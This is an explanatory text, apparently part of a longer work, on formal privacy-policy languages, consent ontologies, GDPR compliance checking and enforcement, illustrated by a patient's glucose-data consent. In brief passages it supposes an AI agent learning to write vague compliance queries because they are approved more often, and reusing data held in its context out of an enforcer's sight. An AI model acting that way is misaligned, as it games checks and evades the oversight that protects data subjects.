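Privacy policy languages are much narrower than deontic logic. A policy in one of them states who may use which data, for what purpose and for how long, and a program checks requests against it. Data-protection law calls the person the data describe the *data subject* and the body that decides how to use the data the *controller*. Ana is the data subject for her glucose readings, and the clinic is a controller. Such a language can express her consent to the sharing fairly well, but not her consent to the dose changes.

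### From P3P to ODRL

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. A website could use P3P to state in a machine-readable file what data it collected, for which purposes and for how long. Users could write their preferences in a companion language, and a program could compare the two. Morel and Pardo (2020) surveyed 23 privacy languages in *SoK* and concluded that most had little or no impact, apart from P3P, which Internet Explorer supported. Pardo and Le Métayer (2019), in *Analysis of Privacy Policies to Enhance Informed Consent (Extended Version)*, object that P3P can't define transfers of data to third parties, such as the one Ana agreed to.

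XACML, from 2003, comes from access control, which decides whether a given user may open a given file. A policy names a type of data and who may access it, and an engine checks each request against the policy. The organisation writes the policy, and the data subject can't write her own. According to Pardo and Le Métayer, XACML doesn't capture purposes, retention times or transfers. The clinic could use it to let the research group open Ana's readings, but not to restrict the group to using them for research.

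The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018, is closer to deontic logic. Its policies consist of permissions, prohibitions and duties, each of which links a party and an action to an asset. Constraints can limit a permission by purpose or date, so an engineer could write a rule that the research group may use Ana's readings for research until Friday. Translating English into such a rule still takes work, and *How to Formalize Different Types of Norms in Multi-agent Systems* sets out a step-by-step procedure, parts of which apply to ODRL.

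Morel and Pardo surveyed 23 privacy policy languages, not including ODRL, and none can record the legal basis for using data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is only one possible basis, and another is the need to perform a contract. A policy in one of these languages may state that a use is allowed, but not that it is allowed because someone consented. This matters when Ana withdraws her consent, because only the uses that depended on it end.

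### PILOT

Pardo and Le Métayer designed their own language, PILOT, for both sides. A controller uses it to state what it plans to do with data, and a data subject uses it to state what she allows. A PILOT policy has three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\textit{policy} &= (\textit{datatype},\ \textit{dcr},\ \textit{TR})\\ \textit{dcr} &= \langle \textit{condition},\ \textit{entity},\ \textit{dur}\rangle\\ \textit{dur} &= \langle \textit{purposes},\ \textit{retention time}\rangle\\ \textit{TR} &= \{\textit{dcr}_1,\ \textit{dcr}_2,\ \ldots\}\end{aligned}$$

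The data usage rule, *dur*, lists the permitted purposes and the date by which the receiver must erase the data. The data communication rule, *dcr*, which governs collection from the data subject, adds who may receive the data and under what condition. The transfer rules, *TR*, have the same form and govern passing the data on to others. The sender checks the condition and the entity, while the receiver must enforce the purposes and the deadline.

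In PILOT, conditions are logical formulas about information on the sender's device, such as "age ≥ 18". PILOT also orders datatypes, entities and purposes from narrow to broad. For example, a city is part of an address, and Google belongs to Alphabet. A newsletter is a kind of advertisement, so a permission to advertise covers newsletters.

Pardo and Le Métayer's main example is Parket, an invented company that runs car parks in France. Its cameras read number plates for billing, which needs no consent because it is part of a contract. Parket also wants to send discounts to frequent customers and to share plates with its sister company, ParketWW, and for this it does need consent. Its policy is

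$$\begin{aligned}(\text{plate},\ &\langle \text{true},\ \text{Parket},\ \langle\{\text{offers}\},\ \text{21 March 2019}\rangle\rangle,\\ &\{\langle \text{true},\ \text{ParketWW},\ \langle\{\text{offers}\},\ \text{26 April 2019}\rangle\rangle\})\end{aligned}$$

The condition "true" means that Parket sets no condition. Alice, a regular customer, wants offers in Lyon, where she lives, and no transfers:

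$$(\text{plate},\ \langle \text{car location}=\text{Lyon},\ \text{Parket},\ \langle\{\text{offers}\},\ \text{21 March 2019}\rangle\rangle,\ \emptyset)$$

Parket broadcasts its policy to cars before they reach the cameras, and Alice's device compares it with hers. One policy is at least as strict as another if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its datatype is the same or narrower.
- Its condition is the same or stronger.
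- Its entity is the same or narrower.
- Each of its purposes falls under some purpose in the other policy.
- Its deadline is no later.
- Each of its transfer rules is at least as strict as some transfer rule in the other policy.

The device may send data only if the controller's policy is at least as strict as Alice's. Parket's policy isn't strict enough, because it covers car parks outside Lyon and because nothing in Alice's policy matches the transfer to ParketWW. The device therefore replies that she doesn't consent. Such comparisons are easy to get backwards. In one of their own examples, Pardo and Le Métayer treat 26 April as an earlier deadline than 21 March of the same year.

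Parket can then propose a compromise. The *join* of two policies keeps the purposes they share, both conditions and the earlier deadline. Here it is exactly Alice's policy. Pardo and Le Métayer's proof that a join is always at least as strict as both originals has a gap. The definition takes the narrower of two entities, but if neither belongs to the other, it takes the second. If a program joins Alice's policy for Parket with an insurer's request, in that order, the result names the insurer, which Alice never mentioned. Her device would still refuse to send anything, because it checks against her original policy. The error does harm only if someone treats the joined policy as a record of what she agreed to.

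If Parket's policy had been strict enough, the device would have consented without asking her. Pardo and Le Métayer think this is better than current practice, in which people accept policies unread because they want to use a service at once. Someone who writes her own policy beforehand can take her time and ask experts for help, and her device interrupts her only for cases the policy doesn't cover. The drawback is that her consent act may happen long before anyone collects her data. The *i* in the consent predicate is then what she knew when she wrote the policy, perhaps years before the car park installed its cameras.

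### Checking a policy for risks

Alice might allow transfers to ParketWW without realising where her data could end up. To warn her, Pardo and Le Métayer use SPIN, a model checker that searches all possible sequences of events in a model for one that violates a given property. The ordinary events are requesting, sending, transferring and using data. They add two possible illegal events, in which ParketWW passes plates to an insurance company, CarInsure, against Alice's policy, and CarInsure uses them to profile her. They suggest that, in practice, assumptions about illegal behaviour could come from databases of companies' past misconduct.

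They then compare two policies for Alice that differ only in whether Parket may transfer her data to ParketWW. If everyone follows the rules, CarInsure never receives her plate number under either policy. The following results include the illegal events.

| Could this happen? | Transfers allowed | Transfers not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Parket receives the plate number | Yes | Yes |
| ParketWW receives it | Yes | No |
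| CarInsure receives it | Yes | No |
| CarInsure uses it for profiling | Yes | No |

SPIN also returns the sequence of events behind a violation, which shows here that CarInsure gets the data only after ParketWW's illegal transfer. Pardo and Le Métayer conclude that Alice should forbid transfers if she wants the offers without the risk of profiling. That advice depends on the two assumptions. The model treats Parket as fully trustworthy, and if Parket could also leak plates to CarInsure, forbidding transfers wouldn't protect her. The answers don't include probabilities, so a remote risk looks the same as a likely one. Model checking also can't show whether people understand such warnings.

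Pardo and Le Métayer say that people have to assess some of what the GDPR requires of consent, including whether there is an imbalance of power or a threat of detriment. They also consider it a matter of judgment whether the recipients and purposes are specific enough, although a database of standard purposes could help. Ana's insurer is a case of possible detriment. Two patients could write identical PILOT policies even if only one of them would face a higher premium for refusing, and a program would treat both as consenting.

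### Reading, adding and overwriting

PILOT doesn't distinguish between reading data and changing them. Tokas and Owe, in *A Formal Framework for Consent Management*, do make this distinction. Their policies are triples of role, purpose and access right, or who, why and how. A patient's consent could contain

$$(\text{Doctor},\ \text{treatment},\ \text{rincr})\qquad(\text{Nurse},\ \text{treatment},\ \text{read})$$

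The right *incr* allows someone to add an entry to a list without reading the other entries, and *rincr* combines it with reading. With *rincr*, the doctor can read the patient's record and add to it, but can't overwrite existing entries. The access rights form a lattice, an ordering where any two elements have a least element above both and a greatest element below both. "No access" is at the bottom and "full access" at the top, and *rincr* is the least right that includes both *read* and *incr*. Roles and purposes have their own orderings, much as in PILOT.

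At run time, each piece of personal data carries a tag with the consent that applies to it, which the system uses to restrict access. Data subjects can change their settings through a simple interface. A formal language doesn't prevent clerical errors. Tokas and Owe's sample consent, for a patient called Olaf, lists the policy for his own doctor twice and omits the general policy for doctors, defined just above it. This is probably a slip, but a program would enforce the consent as written and deny access to every other doctor.

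Both languages cover only part of the predicate from Ana's case.

| Argument | PILOT | Tokas and Owe |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | Owner of the data | Named data subject |
| Receiver | Entity | Role or named person |
| Action | Collect, transfer or use | Read, add or overwrite |
| Purpose | Set of purposes | One purpose per triple |
| Information | Absent | Absent |
| Time | Deadline for erasing | Absent |

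### Consent records in health care

Hospitals need to exchange consent records as well as enforce them. FHIR, a health data format maintained by the standards organisation Health Level Seven (HL7), includes a standard record type, or "resource", for consent. According to Amith, Harris and colleagues (2021) in *Expressing and Executing Informed Consent Permissions Using SWRL*, HL7 planned this resource for four uses: privacy, treatment, research and advance care. The version they describe, 4.0.1, was limited to privacy. They add that it didn't yet address forms with several permissions, although many of the thousands of forms they had reviewed contained more than one.

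*Towards a comprehensive and interoperable representation of consent-based data usage permissions* describes a German national consent template for medical research, with eight statements that patients accept or reject one by one. The digital record marks each statement as "valid" or "not valid", which records the patient's choice but not whether she was informed or chose freely. *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement* reports that some sites tended to store only the broadest permission code, assuming that it implied the narrower ones. The code system didn't state that relationship, so searches for a narrower permission missed patients who had given it. This didn't harm anyone's privacy, but it left willing patients out of studies. PILOT's orderings would have allowed the searches to infer the narrower permissions from the broadest one.

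Milosevic, in *On Computable Expressions of Policies for Digital Health*, uses the FHIR consent resource to illustrate a model from deontic logic. People and programs hold three kinds of tokens: *permits* for permissions, *burdens* for obligations and *embargoes* for prohibitions. A *speech act* changes who holds which tokens, so the model can represent the act of consenting, which static deontic formulas leave out. In his example, a patient permits a broker to search her records for research projects that suit her, and the broker then issues a permit to the researcher. The patient's consent excludes her mental health data.

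Authorisation in Milosevic's model suits consent badly, because someone who *authorises* an action issues a permit and also takes on a burden to help the action happen. In his example, the patient has to ensure that the broker gets access to her record. Ordinary consent creates no such duty, so the clinic has no claim to Ana's help. If an engineer encoded her consent as an authorisation, the program could treat her withdrawal on Wednesday as a breach of duty.

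Milosevic gives AI systems their own role, the automated decision-maker, which makes recommendations and sometimes decisions. He leaves the question of how patients would consent to clinicians using such a system for future work. His only example of a rule about who may give consent requires the person to be of legal age, and Ana meets that requirement even when she is confused at 03:00.

### The Informed Consent Ontology

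An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. The Informed Consent Ontology, which Zheng, Lin and colleagues updated in February 2026 (*Informed Consent Ontology*), covers the consent process as well as its result. According to *The informed consent form navigator*, it represents processes, legal documents, roles and obligations. The ontology defines a *permission directive* as something that prescribes an allowable action that would otherwise be impermissible, which is close to the waiver of a claim.

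Amith and colleagues added if-then rules that let a program derive permissions from a signed form. They used the 2018 consent form of All of Us, a US research programme. Only one of the form's 270 sentences, the participant's statement that she freely chooses to take part, gives permission. Another 130 explain what taking part involves, for example that the programme will store her samples and that researchers may study nearly any topic. A program that stored only the sentence giving permission would omit almost everything about what she had agreed to.

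They wrote four rules and ran them in a standard ontology editor. Two of them conclude that the research team may store or use the participant's blood, urine and saliva. Another concludes that the team will tell her about abnormal results and that she will follow up with a doctor, which is a prediction about her rather than a permission. The remaining rule is the most troubling. Simplified, it has the form

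$$\text{Agrees}(x)\;\rightarrow\;\text{LegallyEffective}(x)\land\text{Explained}(\textit{team},x)$$

From the fact that the participant agreed, the program infers that the team explained the study to her. For valid consent, the explanation belongs on the left of the arrow, as a condition that someone has to check:

$$\text{Agrees}(x)\land\text{Explained}(\textit{team},x)\land\ldots\;\rightarrow\;\text{LegallyEffective}(x)$$

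Amith and colleagues describe some of these conclusions as expectations, and they are reasonable as a list of the team's duties. But they are not evidence that the participant was informed, since the program would reach the same conclusions if nobody had explained anything. The rules are a proof of concept for a single form, and the four use cases don't include a participant whose consent was defective.

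*Integrating a conceptual consent permission model from the informed consent ontology* (2025) implements the approach in software, but with a simulated consent process. It uses the rules to fill in information missing from consent documents, and it names vaccine consent as a future application. Filling these gaps may help a clinician who wants to know what a form implies. It is riskier when a program acts on the result, because the participant may never have considered what the program infers from the form they agreed to.

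### Encoding Ana's data sharing

PILOT is the best fit for Ana's sharing, since it includes purposes, transfers and dates. A first attempt is

$$\begin{aligned}(\text{glucose},\ &\langle \text{true},\ \text{Clinic},\ \langle\{\text{treatment}\},\ \text{Friday}\rangle\rangle,\\ &\{\langle \text{true},\ \text{ResearchGroup},\ \langle\{\text{research}\},\ \text{Friday}\rangle\rangle\})\end{aligned}$$

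If the research group asks to use the readings for research and promises to delete them by Friday, the policy allows the request. If the group also wants to give them to a drug company, the clinic must refuse, because no transfer rule covers the company.

Ana gave Friday as the day the sharing should stop, but PILOT's date is also the deadline for erasing the data. The engineer could put "today is before Friday" in the transfer rule's condition and choose a later date for erasing. But Ana never said how long the researchers could keep her readings, so the engineer has to ask her.

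Ana's withdrawal is harder to encode because none of PILOT's four events is a withdrawal. On Wednesday evening she can replace the policy on her device, but this affects only the readings sent from then on. The readings the clinic already has keep their original policy, which the clinic checks before a transfer, so it could go on sending Monday's readings to the researchers until Friday. An engineer would need to add an event that updates the stored policies. *Formalising privacy regulations with bigraphs* presents a later model that has rules for withdrawing consent.

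### Why the dose limit doesn't fit

None of PILOT's events changes the dose of an insulin pump. An engineer could stretch the language by treating each dose change as a message from the clinic's agent to the pump, with the condition

$$\text{new dose}\le 1.1\times\text{Monday's dose}$$

PILOT's conditions can contain functions and comparisons, so they can express the formula. The formula blocks a 12% increase, allows an 8% increase, and stops several small increases from adding up to a large one. Tokas and Owe's language can't express even this limit, since a right to overwrite the pump's setting would allow any value.

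The condition also passes an 8% increase when it is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Monday's dose is 10 units and that each extra unit lowers Ana's glucose by 50 mg/dL over the next few hours. An 8% increase adds 0.8 units and lowers her glucose by 40. If it would otherwise have been 160, it falls to 120, which is fine. If it would have been 100, it falls to 60, and doctors usually regard anything below 70 as low. To distinguish the two cases, the engineer needs a model of what insulin does:

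$$G(d)=G_0-50\,(d-10)\qquad\text{with the requirement}\qquad G(d)\ge 70$$

Here *d* is the new dose in units, $G_0$ is the glucose level Ana would have reached on Monday's dose, and $G(d)$ is the level she reaches on the new dose. A real model would also need to account for food, exercise and uncertainty.

PILOT cannot express such an equation as a law about how the world changes. Its state consists of the values stored on each device, the policies there, and the data that controllers have received. Ana's latest reading can be one of the values, but no rule connects a change in the dose to her next reading. The engineer could put the equation in a function that the condition calls, which would block the dangerous increase as long as the forecast was right. But SPIN would still search a model in which raising the dose leaves Ana's glucose unchanged, so it could never find the sequence of events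 in which the agent raises the dose, her glucose falls, and she answers the agent's next question while confused.

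## Can software check that personal data are used only with consent?

PILOT compares two policies before any data are transferred. A company also needs to know whether its systems followed those policies afterwards. It can check this by logging what the systems do with personal data and running a program that compares the log with what people agreed to. In the EU, the program also has to reflect the GDPR, which requires much more for consent than a ticked box.

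### The GDPR's conditions

Under Article 4(11), consent is a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the data subject's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds conditions. The controller must be able to demonstrate that she consented. A request for consent in a document that also covers other matters must stand out from them and use plain language. She may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Anyone judging whether she consented freely must consider whether the controller made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Glucose readings are health data, so if the clinic relies on Ana's consent to share them, Article 9 requires that consent to be explicit.

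| Condition | What a log can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrable | A consent record with a time and a scope | Whether Ana or someone else holding her phone tapped the button |
| Affirmative action | A tap on a box that started out empty | Whether she meant to tap it |
| Specific | A separate button for each purpose | Whether "research" is a narrow enough purpose |
| Informed | The text on her screen and how long it stayed there | What she understood |
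| Plain language | The exact wording | Whether patients find it plain |
| Easy withdrawal | The number of taps needed to consent and to withdraw | Whether she knew that she could withdraw |
| Freely given | Whether the clinic turns away patients who say no | Her insurer's warning about the premium |

Even the entries in the middle column depend on what the clinic decided to log. If it logged only the tap and the time, nobody can later tell whether the box started out unticked.

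### Consent, collection and access as events

Companies often revise their privacy policies, and each time they have to work out which old consents still cover what they do. The navigation app Waze, for example, changed its policy up to three or four times a year, according to *Consent verification monitoring* (Robol, Breaux and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes a framework that checks each use of data against the person's whole history of consents.

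The framework uses description logic, a family of logics for sorting things into classes. Description logics can express less than full first-order logic, but in return a program can always reach an answer. A knowledge base in such a logic contains definitions of classes, such as "driving routes are location data", and facts about individual things. Here the individual things are events of three kinds:

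- In a *collection*, data enter the organisation.
- In an *access*, someone in the organisation uses data for a purpose.
- In a *consent*, the data subject authorises a recipient to collect and access a class of data.

Each access therefore has two times, when the organisation collected the data and when it used them. Robol and colleagues need both because consent given today may or may not cover data the organisation already holds.

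Relations in description logic connect only two things, so an engineer can't simply add a date to "the advertiser collected this route". Robol and colleagues represent time by nested classes instead:

$$\textit{Time}\sqsupseteq T_1\sqsupseteq T_2\sqsupseteq T_3\sqsupseteq\dots$$

The class $T_3$ contains every event from step 3 onwards. An event at step 2 or 3 belongs to $T_2$ but not to $T_4$, written $T_2\sqcap\neg T_4$. As time passes, the program adds a new class at the end of the chain and never has to revise an old one.

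Slightly simplified, a consent that lets an advertiser collect location data from step 2 onwards is

$$\textit{consent}_1\in\forall\textit{authorizes}.\big(\textit{Location}\sqcap\exists\textit{collectedBy}.\textit{Advertiser}\sqcap\exists\textit{collectedAt}.T_2\big)$$

Under this formula, the consent can authorise only location data that an advertiser collects at step 2 or later. The formula doesn't require the consent to authorise anything, so a consent that authorised nothing would also satisfy it.

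The consent predicate handles duration and purpose poorly. The command for granting consent has no end date, so an engineer who wanted Ana's sharing to stop on Friday would have to enter a withdrawal on Friday that she never made. Purpose appears only as the recipient's role, so "Advertiser" stands for use in advertising. That works for employees who each do one job, but the clinic's software agent might do two. It might read Ana's glucose under a treatment role, adjust her dose, and then use the same number to answer a researcher's question, and the log would show only one access, for treatment.

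### When a record is missing

If a railway timetable doesn't list a train at 3:15, passengers conclude that there isn't one. Computer scientists call this the *closed-world assumption*. Description logic makes the *open-world assumption*, under which a fact missing from the knowledge base could be either true or false. So if the clinic has no record that Ana agreed to some use of her data, it doesn't follow that she didn't agree or that she refused.

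This is realistic in a way, because consent forms do get lost. But the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating consent, so a compliance check has to block the use when a record is missing. Robol and colleagues want the same result and compare their framework to a rule of denying first and allowing later. To get it, they have to rule out unrecorded facts by hand. A query about a new purpose refers to a set containing exactly the consents available, and each period needs an explicit end such as $\neg T_4$, because otherwise the program allows for the possibility that an event also belongs to later steps.

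The open world also affects what the answers mean. The program tests whether the action in the query could have any instances, given everything in the knowledge base. A "no" guarantees that no available consent covers the action, but a "yes" guarantees only that consent covers part of it. If the clinic asks whether it may send Ana's "health data" to the research group, the program answers yes because she agreed to share her glucose readings, which are health data, even though she never agreed to share her psychiatric notes. Weak permission had the same flaw, since it permitted "surgery" if any one way of operating was acceptable.

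Robol and colleagues therefore tell users to make each query as specific as possible. A programmer who writes the queries in advance can easily do this, but an AI agent that writes its own may learn that vague queries are approved more often.

### A script with two overlapping consents

Robol and colleagues also wrote a small scripting language for testing such histories. A script lists events in order, along with the expected answers, and the tool checks whether the framework gives those answers.

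In the first script, a company collects a user's real-time location for advertising and uses it to work out her driving and walking routes. Driving routes and walking routes are subclasses of real-time location, and no route can be both. The user gives two overlapping consents.

| Step | Events | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She consents to the use of her real-time location (consent 1). The company collects a driving route. | |
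| 2 | She separately consents to the use of driving routes (consent 2). The company collects another. | |
| 3 | She withdraws consent 1 for the future only. | Collect a walking route: no. Collect a driving route: yes. Use the route from step 1: yes. |
| 4 | The company collects a third driving route. | |
| 5 | She withdraws consent 2, for stored data as well. | Collect a driving route: no. Use the route from step 4: no. Use the route from step 1: yes. |

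The framework requires only one valid authorisation for each action. At step 3 the company may still collect driving routes because consent 2 covers them, but no authorisation covers walking routes any more. A system that stored a single "location" setting would have stopped both or neither.

The last answer is surprising because the company may still use the user's driving route from step 1 at step 5, after she has withdrawn both consents. Consent 1 covered that route, and she ended that consent only for the future. By the same reasoning, the company may use the route from step 2, even though she withdrew consent 2 for stored data. It can therefore still base advertising on her driving, even if she thought she had stopped this.

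The answer follows correctly from Robol and colleagues' reading of Article 7, under which a company may go on using the data it already has after an ordinary withdrawal. The article's text is narrower and provides that withdrawal doesn't make *earlier* processing unlawful. Article 17 gives people a right to have data erased when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. A program built on a stricter reading would answer no at the end of the same script.

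### New kinds of data

Another script deals with words whose meaning changes. A company has consents for "Location", which so far has meant position data from the mobile network, and now it wants to use Bluetooth as well. It declares the old class equivalent to "CellularLocation" and creates a new, broader class above both, because widening "Location" itself would also widen every old consent. If a user withdrew her old consent and then agrees to Bluetooth, the check correctly allows Bluetooth data and refuses mobile network data.

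Robol and colleagues consider it harmless to add narrower classes beneath an existing one, because these only subdivide what the consent already covered. But it is hard to tell whether the consent did cover them. In the first script, the company infers routes by combining location with readings from the phone's accelerometer, which a user who agreed to "real-time location" may not have expected. AI systems make such inferences far more common. Suppose a model learned to use Ana's glucose readings to estimate when she eats and sleeps. If an engineer filed "mealtimes" under "glucose data", Monday's consent would cover them and the check would pass.

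Robol and colleagues leave machine learning to future work, but they suggest a rule for it. An organisation that combines datasets should use the results only for purposes that all of the datasets share. If people gave their purchase histories for advertising and their health data for treatment, there may be no shared purpose, and setting insurance premiums would certainly be excluded. The rule protects people well if the organisation records which data went into each result. With a large model trained on data from many sources, the organisation would have to do this for every answer the model gives.

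### How fast is the check?

Robol and colleagues tested whether the method was practical by simulating one data subject using one application. Each day the program checked whether the application could collect and access data, and the application then did both. Each week the company added a new data type and a new recipient. Every 90 days it updated its policy, and the data subject replaced her old consent with a new one. They ran each simulation five times on an ordinary laptop and averaged the times.

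Adding facts to the knowledge base took less than 0.02 seconds, apart from occasional spikes. The daily check, which reasons about those facts, took 2.7 seconds after 90 days and 6.7 seconds after a year. The time grows because the program never deletes anything from the history.

At 6.7 seconds per person, one such laptop could check about 12,900 people a day. Checks for different people can run in parallel, so a service with ten million users could check them all daily with around 775 laptops, which is affordable. But real histories may be more complicated than the simulated ones. The simulated user accepts every new policy, and the simulations cover only two of the five kinds of change that Robol and colleagues describe.

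Daily checks can also detect a withdrawal of consent hours late. If the clinic runs its check at 06:00 and Ana withdraws consent at 20:00 on Wednesday, the clinic finds out ten hours later. Robol and colleagues suggest checking whenever someone gives or withdraws consent or the policy changes, since only those events can alter the result. They also suggest reducing the work by using fewer and broader data types and purposes. This second suggestion is a poor one, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific, and broad classes speed up the check by reducing what it tests.

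### Rules about order and deadlines

Other researchers use *metric first-order temporal logic*, which can express both the order of events and the time between them. A consent rule in this style could be

$$\Box\,\forall x,p.\;\mathsf{Use}(x,p)\rightarrow\big(\neg\mathsf{Withdraw}(x,p)\;\mathcal{S}\;\mathsf{Consent}(x,p)\big)$$

The box means "at every moment" and $\mathcal{S}$ means "since". Whenever someone uses *x*'s data for purpose *p*, *x* must have consented to *p* at some point and not have withdrawn that consent since. Programs that evaluate such formulas treat the log as complete. If the log contains no consent, the part after the arrow is false, and the use counts as a violation. The method therefore denies use by default, a rule that Robol and colleagues had to construct. But the logic has no built-in hierarchy of classes, so an engineer has to state explicitly that a driving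 route is location data.

In *Monitoring the GDPR?*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois identified the parts of the regulation that a program can monitor and wrote them in this logic. They then ran the monitoring tool MonPoly on log data from industry and found actual violations. Robol and colleagues object that Arfelt, Basin and Debois's version of consent leaves out purpose, the *p* in the formula above. Without it, Ana's consent to research would also count as consent to marketing.

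A monitor reports a violation only after it has happened, when Ana's readings may already have left the clinic. An enforcer intervenes beforehand to prevent it. In Hublet, Basin and Krstić's *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, enforcers can *suppress* some of a system's actions and *cause* others. After Ana withdraws consent, an enforcer could suppress a transfer of her data or cause the data to be deleted. Deadlines are harder to enforce because they can pass while the system is idle, and an enforcer that only reacts to the system's next action could miss them. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, presents an algorithm for enforcing such policies proactively, without waiting for the system to act.

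*Enforcing the GDPR* applies this approach to web applications and reports three case studies in which a prototype added only modestly to development effort and running time. It covers the most relevant privacy rules "that can be enforced at runtime". An enforcer can therefore block the use of Ana's data, but it can't enforce most of the right-hand column of the table above, such as the requirement that she understand a form.

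Someone must also first translate the law into logic, which *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić) treats as a separate task. If the translator adopts the generous reading of Article 7, the enforcer will let the company use the driving route from step 1 every time, even if the software works correctly. Alongside runtime enforcement, *Mechanizing Privacy* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) describes a second approach, which is to build privacy rules into the model from which developers design the system.

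Enforcement also requires developers to instrument the application so that each relevant action produces an event the enforcer can detect. An AI agent based on a language model can reuse data without producing such an event. Once it has read Ana's glucose level, the number stays in its context, and the agent can use it in a later task without opening the database again. The enforcer detects only the first read, which was permitted. To catch the later use, developers would have to track what information goes into each of the agent's outputs, or clear its context before each new purpose.

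### What should a consent record contain?

A consent event in the framework of Robol and colleagues consists of a class of data, a recipient, a data subject and a time. It doesn't include how the company obtained the consent. Pandit, Debruyne and colleagues (2019), in *GConsent*, designed an ontology that also covers this. They argue that demonstrating compliance requires information about how a company obtained and used a consent and how that consent changed over time, and that earlier models left some of this out.

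The extra information is useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a regulator decides that one version of a clinic's consent screen was misleading. If each record identifies the screen that the patient saw, the clinic can find every consent it obtained that way and stop relying on it. If the records contain only names and times, the clinic has to ask everyone again or keep relying on consents that may be invalid.

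GConsent uses OWL, a standard ontology language based on description logic, so it inherits the open-world assumption. It can describe a consent in detail, but a missing description doesn't block anything by itself. Robol and colleagues mention another OWL-based system, SPECIAL, which checks compliance automatically and also covers security measures and cross-border data transfers.

The survey *Consent through the lens of semantics* calls for solutions that cover the whole life of a consent, including how well users understand the request and how they decide. An ontology can include a field for comprehension, but someone still has to find out how well each user understood the request.

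### Recorded choices and real ones

Cookie banners produce consent records on an enormous scale, but such a record can prove little. It looks the same whichever banner design produced it. According to the German news article *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026), banners are often manipulative and people often just click them away. Robol and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that small changes to a consent pop-up can greatly affect what people choose.

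No single record shows that a design swayed someone, but many records together can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website randomly shows its visitors one of two banners with the same text and purposes. With design A, 90% accept, and with design B, 40% do. Then at least 50% of visitors would accept under A and not under B:

$$P(\text{accept under A, not under B})\;\ge\;0.9-0.4\;=\;0.5$$

So at least five in nine consents recorded under A depend on the design. The website's operator can't tell which ones, and B may itself bias people towards refusal. Still, a regulator could apply this test to data that many companies already collect when they compare banner designs.

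### Consent signals from the browser

If banners distort people's choices, people could instead choose once in their browser, which would send the choice to every website. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rules for this in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*, websites and apps would have to accept consent through automated, machine-readable mechanisms, and browser makers would have to let users grant or refuse it. The German article adds that the proposed Article 88b exempted news media and let users decide for each website separately.

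Browsers began to offer a "Do Not Track" setting more than 15 years ago, but nobody had to obey it and the advertising industry ignored it. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*, contrasts this with Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. Twelve US states require websites to honour it, and hundreds of thousands of websites do. Kollnig has worked on such technology and supports the Commission's proposal. He reports that the governments opposing it feared for the advertising revenue of news media, and that Google encouraged this fear.

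The American success carries over only partly, because Global Privacy Control sends refusals, which can be valid even when they are sweeping and ill-informed. Consent under the GDPR has to be specific and informed, and a user who ticks "allow advertising" in her browser in January knows nothing about a website she first visits in June. PILOT's policies have the same weakness because they are also written in advance. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the groups, which want the signal restored, are asking for signals that bind each controller for each purpose. This would fill in the controller and the purpose in the consent predicate, but still not the information the person had when consenting.

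The proposal may not become law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text deletes Article 88b, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared. Parliament could still try to restore the article.

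Software could check one rule in the governments' text almost perfectly. After a refusal, a website would have to wait at least four months before asking again. Temporal logic can express this directly, and both the refusal and the new request appear in the website's own log. A system that stores only permissions would have to record refusals too.

According to Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage »*, the same text would let companies train AI models on personal data without prior consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest", though people would keep a right to object. A compliance program would then have to search for an objection instead of consent, and if it found no record of either, the company could go ahead.

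## How is consent between people and software agents modelled, and whose consent counts?

Compliance software checks consent that people have already given to a company. A software agent has a harder job because, before each action, it must work out whether it needs consent, from whom, and how to ask for it.

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, said that AI research had hardly touched this problem. Computer systems applied consent "in a purely uninterpreted manner", with no way to represent or reason about it. The usual practice was *notice and choice*, where an organisation tells people what it will do with their data and asks them to agree. Singh said this practice spread because it is easy to implement.

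Singh gives the example of a photo-sharing app. Alice's software agent is about to post a picture of Alice with her friends. Alice has agreed, but the post also affects her friends, so the agent should make sure that they consent too. Ideally, Singh thinks, anyone whom an action harms or might harm must consent to it.

### Singh's nine criteria

Singh lists nine criteria for consent. He groups them by three standards that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied to all communication.

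| Standard | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | Others can observe the consent |
| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces the giver |
| Subjective | Truth | The giver's beliefs are true and include the relevant facts |
| Subjective | Capacity | The giver is mentally fit |
| Subjective | Cognition | The giver has the right beliefs and intentions |
| Subjective | Attention | The giver is actually thinking about it |
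| Practical | Statutes | The giver meets legal requirements, such as a minimum age |
| Practical | Power | The receiver doesn't subjugate the giver |
| Practical | Honesty | The receiver doesn't mislead the giver |

These criteria are finer than information, capacity and freedom, which helps to show who is at fault. Because the threat to raise Ana's premium comes from her insurer and not from the party receiving her consent, her consent to the sharing can meet the criterion of power but fail the criterion of free will. If she misunderstands the research because of a mistaken newspaper article, her consent meets the criterion of honesty but fails the criterion of truth.

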